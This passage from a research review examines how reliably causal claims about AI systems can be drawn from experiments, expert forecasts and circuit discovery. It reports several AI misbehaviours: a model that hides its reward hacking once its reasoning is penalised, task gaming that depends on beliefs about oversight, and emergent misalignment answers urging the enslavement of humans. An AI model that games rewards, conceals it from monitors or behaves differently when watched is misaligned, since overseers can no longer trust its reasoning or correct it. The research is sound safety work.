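Under such a penalty, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A designer who believes that a model cheats because it first writes down its intention to cheat might well expect the penalty to reduce cheating.

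Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, there were about four times as many silent hacks at the end as at the start (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 ≈ 4.1).

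Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that applied the penalty, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore likely caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway because models often find more shortcuts as training continues. The accident does show that a model can mention hacking less without hacking less. A causal graph learned from the reasoning alone would have wrongly shown hacking decreasing.

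### Changing the structure of a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, changed who did what in a team of agents, rather than intervening on activations or training. The agents' first task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, since catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between the two goals, and the safety score was the share of cases caught.

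One agent working alone tended to choose safety, but a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers, caught far fewer cases. The score fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, and by about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that having the agents check each other's work, probably the fix most engineers would try, did not reliably close the gap. They tested review by dedicated reviewers, by other programmers and by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though unevenly on two models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which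 the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

They attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. To test this, they recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement remained among runs that matched on all three. The table gives the average gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

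| Change | Gain | Gain with the three behaviors held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of nine | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The behaviors account for most of the benefit of a safety lead but almost none of the benefit of the document, which presumably made the programmers more cautious from the start.

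The first column supports a causal claim better than the second. It is experimental, because Srinivasan and colleagues set the team's structure themselves. They only observed the testing, noticing and fixing in the second column. A manager who divided up the work sensibly might have made both testing and a safe program more likely, in which case the second column would overstate the effect of testing. Another language model identified these behaviors from the transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced its judgments.

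The results also depended on the task. In a second experiment, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models in this experiment, at 3 points, and the three behaviors explained the gap less clearly. A team that had run only the sepsis experiment would have been wrong about which model to worry about.

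### States the network never reaches

Interventions inside a network can mislead in ways that changing a team's structure does not. For example, they may force the network into a state that never occurs in use. Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value does this by design. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject synonym features at six times their natural strength to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym. We may not be able to infer what the network normally does from its response to such a push, just as we learn little about a vitamin's role in the diet from the effect of a massive dose.

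Researchers can respond by using activations that the model itself produced, as in activation patching, although combining an old activation with a new context may still be unusual. They can also vary the intervention's strength and report results for the whole range. Jacopin found that the most effective strength varied from 1 to 25 between setups, so testing only one strength could easily miss an effect or exaggerate it.

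The other safeguard is to repeat the intervention with equal strength in a random direction. Jacopin did this with features for rhyming words. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting the real feature just before the rhyme raised the probability of its word to 0.48, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.000004. The size of the effect was therefore specific to the feature. But the random features also had their greatest effect at the last token before the rhyme, so the location was not evidence about rhyming. In one of the Qwen models, the real feature was only four times as effective as the best random one, and Jacopin did not count that result as a success.

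### Parts that stand in for one another

If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, disabling only one will change nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it has no effect. Ma and Rui encountered this problem when they tried to find which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect. Patching the three most likely heads together did almost nothing, but patching five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines, nearly three-quarters of the effect of replacing the entire activation.

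Information can also bypass the place a researcher alters. Steering at the line break works slightly less well than steering at the last word, and Maar and colleagues suspect this is because information about the rhyme can still reach later tokens directly from the unaltered word.

Experimenters can respond by altering components in groups or by blocking every route the information could take. They can't try every group, because even 100 heads form about 75 million groups of five. Ma and Rui chose which heads to group by measuring how strongly each head, at the line break, drew on the last word of the first line. Here too, observation and prior knowledge guide the experiment. Because some groups go untested, positive and negative results deserve different weight. If changing A changes B, with suitable controls, then A has a causal route to B. If B doesn't change, the route may still exist,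 and a designer who expected it has grounds to ask for a broader test.

### Features that don't match their labels

A feature's label is a researcher's summary of the texts that activate it, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels very rough. If a feature is mislabeled, an experiment on it may show a real effect but support the wrong causal arrow. In Jacopin's study, injecting a feature for a rhyming word at the line break made the model write that word first in the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme at the end stayed the same. The injection did not make the model plan to end the line with the word, and the feature seemed to mean "write this word now".

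Jacopin found these features by looking for ones that directly promote a word, because the tools for tracing back from a finished line were not available for those models. That search may have missed planning features, so the failure doesn't show that the models have no plans. The effect also depended heavily on which feature was injected. In one model, replacing a single feature changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The circuits that such methods find can be unstable in other ways too.

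The best answer to this objection is to test something that the label predicts and competing labels don't. A "write this word now" feature would not have made Claude rearrange the middle of a line so that it could end in "habit". Researchers can also avoid labels by patching a whole activation, but then they learn less about what it contains.

Experimenters also have to make sure that their prediction could fail. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their method holds the earlier layers at chosen values during an intervention, so some effects in those layers agree with the attribution graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

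### The cost of retraining

The replies so far help little when the disputed cause is a training choice. A patched run takes seconds, but testing ten disputed training choices one at a time would take eleven training runs, and testing every combination would take 1,024. Few companies would pay for that many runs of a frontier model, and Google has evidence about penalized reasoning only because of a mistake in a small run.

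The usual reply is that the training runs can be small. For example, the test of whether instruction-following leads to better mathematics needed only a little fine-tuning. But results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, as the rhyming experiments show, and even a little training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior far outside that subject, as in emergent misalignment.

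Some questions about training can be replaced with questions that are easier to test. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A team can vary what a prompt implies about all three without retraining the model. That would show what triggers the behavior in the finished model, but not which part of training produced it.

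For the second question, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. If the measurements prove reliable, a developer could use them to pick the one or two training choices worth another run.

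## How reliable are experts' causal beliefs about AI systems?

No team can test every disputed arrow in a causal diagram, so even one that prefers experiments has to rely on its experts' beliefs for the rest. Researchers can check experts' causal beliefs by asking them to predict the effect of changing a training method or a tool. The best evidence on how often experts are right comes from a few studies that compared such predictions with the results.

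### Picking the better of two methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways to trick a model into breaking its rules, and asked which method in each pair had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs came from natural language processing, and five researchers worked on each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction.

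The majority of the five researchers was right about 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than tossing a coin. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63%, so they may have had some skill, but probably not much.

The best researcher on each topic did better, at 60.0%. However, Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their scores on these same pairs, which favors those who were lucky. Each topic had about nine pairs. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the luckiest would average 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that even the best researchers could predict the results.

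The researchers agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by flipping coins. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each person's answer also counts towards the majority, which raises the match rate. Five coin flips split 5–0 in 2 of 32 cases, 4–1 in 10 and 3–2 in 20, so on average a flip matches the majority 69% of the time.

Strong agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right, either. If five people make independent mistakes and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. And if all five learned the same mistaken rule from the same papers, their majority is no more reliable than any one of them. Wen and colleagues found a plausible rule of this kind, which is to favor the more mathematically complex method. In pairs where that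 method had lost, people often wrongly chose it because of its complexity.

The study covers one field, and Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset. Their AI predictor got 77% of all test pairs right but only 64.4% of these. The methods also came from published papers, which excludes most obviously bad ideas. Most importantly, the researchers judged methods they had not built, using only summaries, so designers might do better with a system they know.

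### Developers in their own code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of people who had that advantage. The AI evaluation organization METR ran the trial with 16 programmers, who worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

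| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Every group was wrong about the direction of the effect. The economists and machine-learning experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and Becker and colleagues paid them according to their accuracy.

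After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. They could easily make this mistake because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. By contrast, their forecasts of how long a task would take were fairly good. The correlation with the actual times was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They had years of practice at comparing such forecasts with the outcome. Similarly, the designers of an AI system see what it does every day, but not what it would have done if one component had been different.

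The tools have improved since then. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for that reason. The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still good evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts, which were about the 2025 tools.

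Some evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI will help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the developers' beliefs were useful for ranking tasks even if they were unreliable about the average effect.

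People may also become more cautious once they know about past errors. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects its staff had its earlier findings in mind.

### A training result that surprised the field

The effects of training choices are harder to judge from experience, since few people see the same model trained in two ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As one would expect, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

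The model's behavior also changed outside of coding. When Betley and colleagues asked it neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. An answer counted as misaligned if another language model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and it was coherent enough to judge. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

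They used three other training datasets to find the cause.

| Training data | Possible cause it tests | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code without a warning | | 20% of answers |
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code | Almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | The code itself | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | A general loss of restraint | Almost none |

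The third row is the most informative because the code is identical and only the apparent reason for writing it has changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model became misaligned because of the perceived intent behind the code. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, added in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that nothing in the training data rewarded the model for continuing to behave well elsewhere.

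Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who had not heard about the results. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, which included the real ones. According to Evans's announcement of the paper, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The long list was a sensible precaution, because after publication many people said they had expected the result. The article in *Nature* gives no figures from the survey, and a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so it's hard to say how confident respondents had been that nothing like this would happen.

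Betley and colleagues write in the article's supplement that they know of nobody who had predicted such behavior. They found it by accident during a project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. One of them says in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that they were very lucky, because the discovery required several separate steps, any of which could easily not have happened.

We can't tell from these famous failures how often experts are wrong, because results that everyone predicted attract less attention. Emergent misalignment, METR's trial and Anthropic's mistaken expectation that Claude improvises its rhymes are well known because the results were surprising.

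### The second explanation

Many researchers came to believe that the model infers a malicious intent from its training data, but later experiments have cast some doubt on this explanation. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on harmless preferences about either aesthetics or toilet humor and the like. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% (54 of 918) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on the toilet humor set. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. These rates are well below the 20% for GPT-4o, but they suggest that some misalignment can appear without malicious examples.

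The effect also depends on details that look unimportant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment in the same way, and at first a small number of good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. This later turned out to be largely due to a difference in response length. After correcting for length, the paper found that the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice of questions, and that models with similar rates can behave very differently.

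This later work concerns the variable between insecure code and broad misalignment. It doesn't undermine the effect itself, which is supported by a comparison with otherwise similar training on secure code. The belief that perceived intent mediates the effect is still an expert's causal belief, although a much better informed one than the belief that there was no effect.

### Language models as experts

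Several methods for combining beliefs with data use a language model as the expert, so how well these models predict matters too. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that ordinary language models did no better than chance. The AI predictor that beat the human researchers was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to search the literature. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, seven more than the human majority.

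By late 2026, models did better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing solutions to eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying toxic comments. Language models had proposed and carried out the ideas. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

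The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the ideas. Its R² was 0.49, which means that its predictions and the real outcomes shared about half of their variation. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and had an R² of 0.13. All five underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a change of about 1.2. Its R² also varied widely between tasks and was 0.94 for toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds.

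We can't compare the 82% directly with the human researchers' 48.9%, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and a model may be able to recognize many of these. They also had no human predictors. In a secondary result that is encouraging for designers, the three strongest models predicted better when they saw the code change as well as a description of it, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

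*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, proposing experiments and interpreting their results. Models worked on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to adversarial prompts, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions without AI advice. Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

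The same model therefore made fairly rough predictions about untested ideas but outperformed experts when it could test its ideas as it went. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, which many safety questions lack. Still, a team will probably learn more by asking a language model which experiment would settle a disputed causal arrow than by asking it whether the arrow exists.

### Do experts draw the same graph?

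A designers' graph contains many beliefs that someone has to elicit and record, and there has been little research on how consistently people do this. *CKH* (2022) proposes measuring agreement between experts when building causal graphs, which, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had done. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reviewed 72 published graphs and found that 50 gave no basis for their arrows and only 11 came with any report of expert involvement.

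In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people about the causal links in the Asia network, a textbook example with eight variables about lung disease. Participants read descriptions of the variables but did not see the network. Some were highly confident about almost everything, while others' confidence varied from question to question. The group broadly agreed on some links but was divided on others.

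Lin and colleagues asked people two kinds of question. The first was whether A directly affects B, B directly affects A, or neither. The second was how strongly they believed, on a scale from −10 to 10, that A affects B, either directly or through other variables. In the network, smoking leads to shortness of breath only through lung disease, so a well-informed person would answer "neither" to the first question and give a positive rating on the second. Two designers with the same beliefs can therefore appear to disagree if they understand "causes" differently.

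Some disagreement arises even later, when someone turns the expert's words into a graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a study in which two research assistants drew graphs from the same written statements. When one drew a link, the other also drew it 77% of the time, but their graphs were identical only 51% of the time. These graphs were small, whereas the median graph in Tennant and colleagues' review of health research had 29 arrows. If each arrow had an independent 77% chance of a match, two assistants would agree on all 29 about once in 2,000 attempts.

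The format in which people express their causal beliefs matters too. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* also mentions a study in which people described their beliefs both as a list and as a drawing. The lists predicted their choices well, but the drawings predicted neither their choices nor their lists. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software package for causal analysis, warns that experts in a subject sometimes confuse correlation with causation when asked for a graph.

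Experts' causal assumptions can also contradict facts the experts established themselves. In *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, the researchers preregistered a causal graph in which no outcome affected another. But they had also decided to count every study without a control group as neither randomized nor blinded, so having a control group partly determined the other two outcomes. They later called the assumption that the outcomes didn't affect each other "likely false", tested the independences their graph implied, and added the missing arrows.

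### Four ways to ask

Structured procedures can prevent some of these errors. In the four best-known procedures, experts first answer privately, so that the most senior or talkative person doesn't determine everyone else's answers.

Experts don't need to meet to use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator collects their answers and reasons, circulates them without names, and asks everyone to reconsider. This continues for two or more rounds, until the answers stop changing. Lin and colleagues point to BARD, a project that applies Delphi to causal networks.

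In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts meet in a workshop. They first write down their own ranges for an uncertain quantity, and the facilitator turns these into probability distributions that everyone can see. After the group discusses them, the facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would reasonably believe, and the group agrees on one distribution to represent that. This distribution need not match any expert's own view.

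IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies within that range. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to check whether everyone understood the question the same way. Each expert revises their answers privately, and the facilitator averages them. For the designers of an AI system, the discussion would catch the confusion between direct and indirect effects.

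Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't treat the experts as equals. It first tests them on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. A safety team could use experiments that it has already run, asking, for example, by how many percentage points refusals changed when someone removed a paragraph from the system prompt. For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them. The calibration score is

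C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall into bin i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose three engineers answer 20 seed questions. The numbers are invented:

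| Engineer | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Cleo | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% |

The information score is higher for narrower ranges, and an engineer's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Ana is perfectly calibrated but gives wide ranges, so Ben gets slightly more weight. Cleo gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most convincing in a meeting, but half of the true answers fall outside her ranges when only a tenth should, so she gets almost no weight.

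### Scoring beliefs about arrows

An arrow either exists or doesn't, so a simpler score will do. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the arrow exists and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a designer gives ten arrows a probability of 0.9 each, and experiments confirm six of them:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

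The designer was right more often than not, but would have scored better by answering 0.5 every time, which would have given a score of 0.25. Answering 0.6 every time would have given 0.24. A team that wants to use such probabilities as a prior should first check for this kind of overconfidence.

### How much the procedures help

The evidence for these procedures is reasonably good, though it comes from other fields. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that in 12 studies it was more accurate than averaging separate answers, and in two it was less accurate. In a test of IDEA, 76 people predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' predictions, and discussion improved both.

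In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 applications of the classical model. On held-back seed questions, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33. The gain came from narrower ranges, although calibration was somewhat worse. Lin and colleagues found a similar result for causal order in a simulation with one good expert, three moderate ones and one poor one. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts recovered the true order more clearly than averaging did.

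But no procedure can supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. If the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study had discussed the 45 pairs over several Delphi rounds, they might have agreed more without being right more often. The respondents who found emergent misalignment surprising could have reached a firm consensus that it wouldn't happen.

Seed questions also have to resemble the disputed belief. If METR had tested the developers in its study on how long tasks take, they would have looked like good forecasters, and their belief that AI was saving them time would have received far too much weight. For a belief about how a model will respond to a change in training, the seed questions should be about earlier changes in training, but few teams have run enough of these to provide 20 questions.

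### Which beliefs deserve more trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about the value of intuition, but in 2009 they concluded that it is trustworthy only if the environment is regular and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities from feedback. Some beliefs of an AI system's designers meet these conditions far better than others.

Anyone can check the facts that the code enforces, so nobody needs intuition for them. The designers should look them up instead of relying on memory. The COVID researchers overlooked an arrow that followed from their own definitions, and the calculator's designers hadn't noticed that their code gave the math tools to the manager.

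Experts' causal beliefs are also fairly reliable when they can watch the events happen in order. When doctors and other specialists drew a causal graph for *Urinary tract infections in children*, many of the links were so clear that the researchers saw no need for a full Delphi process. Similarly, an agent's engineers can often see that a retry followed a timeout, although they may be wrong about why the model retried.

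Designers also get plenty of feedback on how a model usually behaves, such as which tasks it tends to fail. The beliefs they form from this feedback resemble the METR developers' forecasts of task length. A team can reasonably use these beliefs to decide what to examine first, but not to predict what would happen if it changed something.

Predictions about how an untried change will affect learned behavior deserve the least trust. In Wen and colleagues' study, the upper end of the interval around the majority's score is only 63%. A designer who is 90% sure of such a prediction should be able to point to a record of similar predictions that came true.

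This is especially important for missing arrows. In ordinary software, the code can guarantee that one component doesn't affect another, but in a trained network almost everything can affect everything else. The belief that training on insecure code would affect only the code a model writes assumed a missing arrow, and nothing in the design of GPT-4o enforced it.

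## How reliable are causal models learned from AI systems?

A discovered graph depends both on the data and on the analysts' choices, such as which prompts to use and how large an effect must be to count. Researchers can therefore check a graph by deriving it again with different but equally reasonable choices. If the two graphs are incompatible, at most one of them can be right. Researchers have run this check most thoroughly on circuits inside language models, where they can repeat an analysis thousands of times.

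### How circuit discovery works

Besides attention heads, the layers of a language model contain MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. Each component takes the outputs of earlier components as input, and circuit discovery treats each of these links as a separate connection. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 connections. Researchers use circuit discovery to find the few connections that produce a particular behavior.

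A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They pair the sentence with a corrupted version whose names no longer point to Mary, and then proceed roughly as follows:

1. Use activation patching to send the corrupted value through one connection, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. This is the connection's score for that sentence.
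2. Average each connection's scores over many sentences.
3. Keep the connections with the highest averages.

Computing exact scores takes two model runs for each connection on each sentence, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 sentences. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from the model's gradients (how its output responds to very small changes). Another method, ACDC, removes each connection in turn and restores it only if the output changes by at least a set threshold. Early removals affect later ones, as in the PC algorithm.

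To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery. The result depends on which connections they leave active. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the circuit-finding algorithm rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

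### 15,840 ways to analyze one model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of their systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether a circuit could provide this documentation, given that a second analyst might choose different settings and find a different circuit. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and success criteria before the main run in August 2026.

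The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. It varied seven choices: how to score connections, how to disable them, how to corrupt the prompts, how to evaluate the circuit, where to set the size threshold, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation, such as "early layers, many components" or "late layers, few components".

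Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a statement, and two of them picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

Many of the differences were contradictions. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behavior mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Overall, 47.9% of the statements named early layers and 43.6% named late ones, so one analyst would have written "early" and the other "late" in about 42% of pairs (2 × 0.479 × 0.436).

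Standardizing the analysis helped less than one might hope:

| What the two analyses share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Model, task and software only | 73.2% |
| Also the sampled prompts | 73.1% |
| Also the way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Also the evaluation measure | 59.4% |
| Also the circuit's size, with statements reduced to "early", "middle" or "late" | 27.1% |

Each later row adds one thing to the first row, not to the row above it. The figure in the last row is low partly because more than a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and circuits that large always produced the same statement. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 connections, the full statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

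Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits gave different statements in 27.5% of pairs and the random sets in 42.3%. When size varied, the random sets looked more stable than the circuits, with different statements in only 67.7% of pairs, but this was because any random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so yields the same statement. Circuit discovery therefore finds something real about the model, though not enough to meet even the loosest of Mahale's criteria, which required 80% of the combinations to give the same statement.

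The 73.2% figure gives equal weight to every combination that produced a statement, whereas real analysts tend to follow defaults and copy each other, so it is not the probability that two real laboratories would disagree. One evaluation measure accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations, instead of the planned 25%, because far more circuits failed under the others. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared.

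### Several explanations that pass every test

Some of this disagreement might remain even with unlimited data and perfect measurements. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. The researchers looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons. On average, they found 535.8 interpretations consistent with each circuit's activity, or about 45,500 explanations in total for one trivial function.

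They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for the neurons that carry it out. An algorithm passed if changing one of its variables always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. In all, they found 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons. Interventions show what particular changes do, but they can't settle every dispute, because several different summaries of the network can predict all the results correctly.

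The ambiguity resembles that of equivalent causal graphs. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

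### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts affects the scores of connections in GPT-2 small. A connection's exact score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Scores from edge attribution patching varied more, often by more than their average. A connection with a score near the cutoff can therefore easily fall on either side of it, depending on the prompts.

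They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition, and searched for a circuit in each. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either one. The average overlap was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 72. Overlap was higher for newly generated prompts (about 0.79) and paraphrased ones (about 0.80). Drawing with repetition is a harsher test because each new dataset leaves out about a third of the original prompts.

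Changing the settings reduced reliability more. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two reasonable setups for a year-comparison task produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three connections in common. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so standard evaluation would not have favored either.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish these results from their earlier ones. We would expect unstable circuits if several explanations are equally valid, but better estimates or more prompts might remove some of the instability. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

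### Whether different circuits do different things

Two circuits with few connections in common may still carry out the same computation. To test whether this happens, Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They searched separately with rare, fairly common and very common words, and the resulting circuits differed. From this difference alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models have a special mechanism for rare words.

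However, the connections found with only one group of words were useful for all the groups. Adding them to the shared part of the circuit improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. The researchers also trained small models to use two truly different mechanisms, and their method detected the difference. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. If a model has redundant routes, small details of the prompts can determine which one the search removes.

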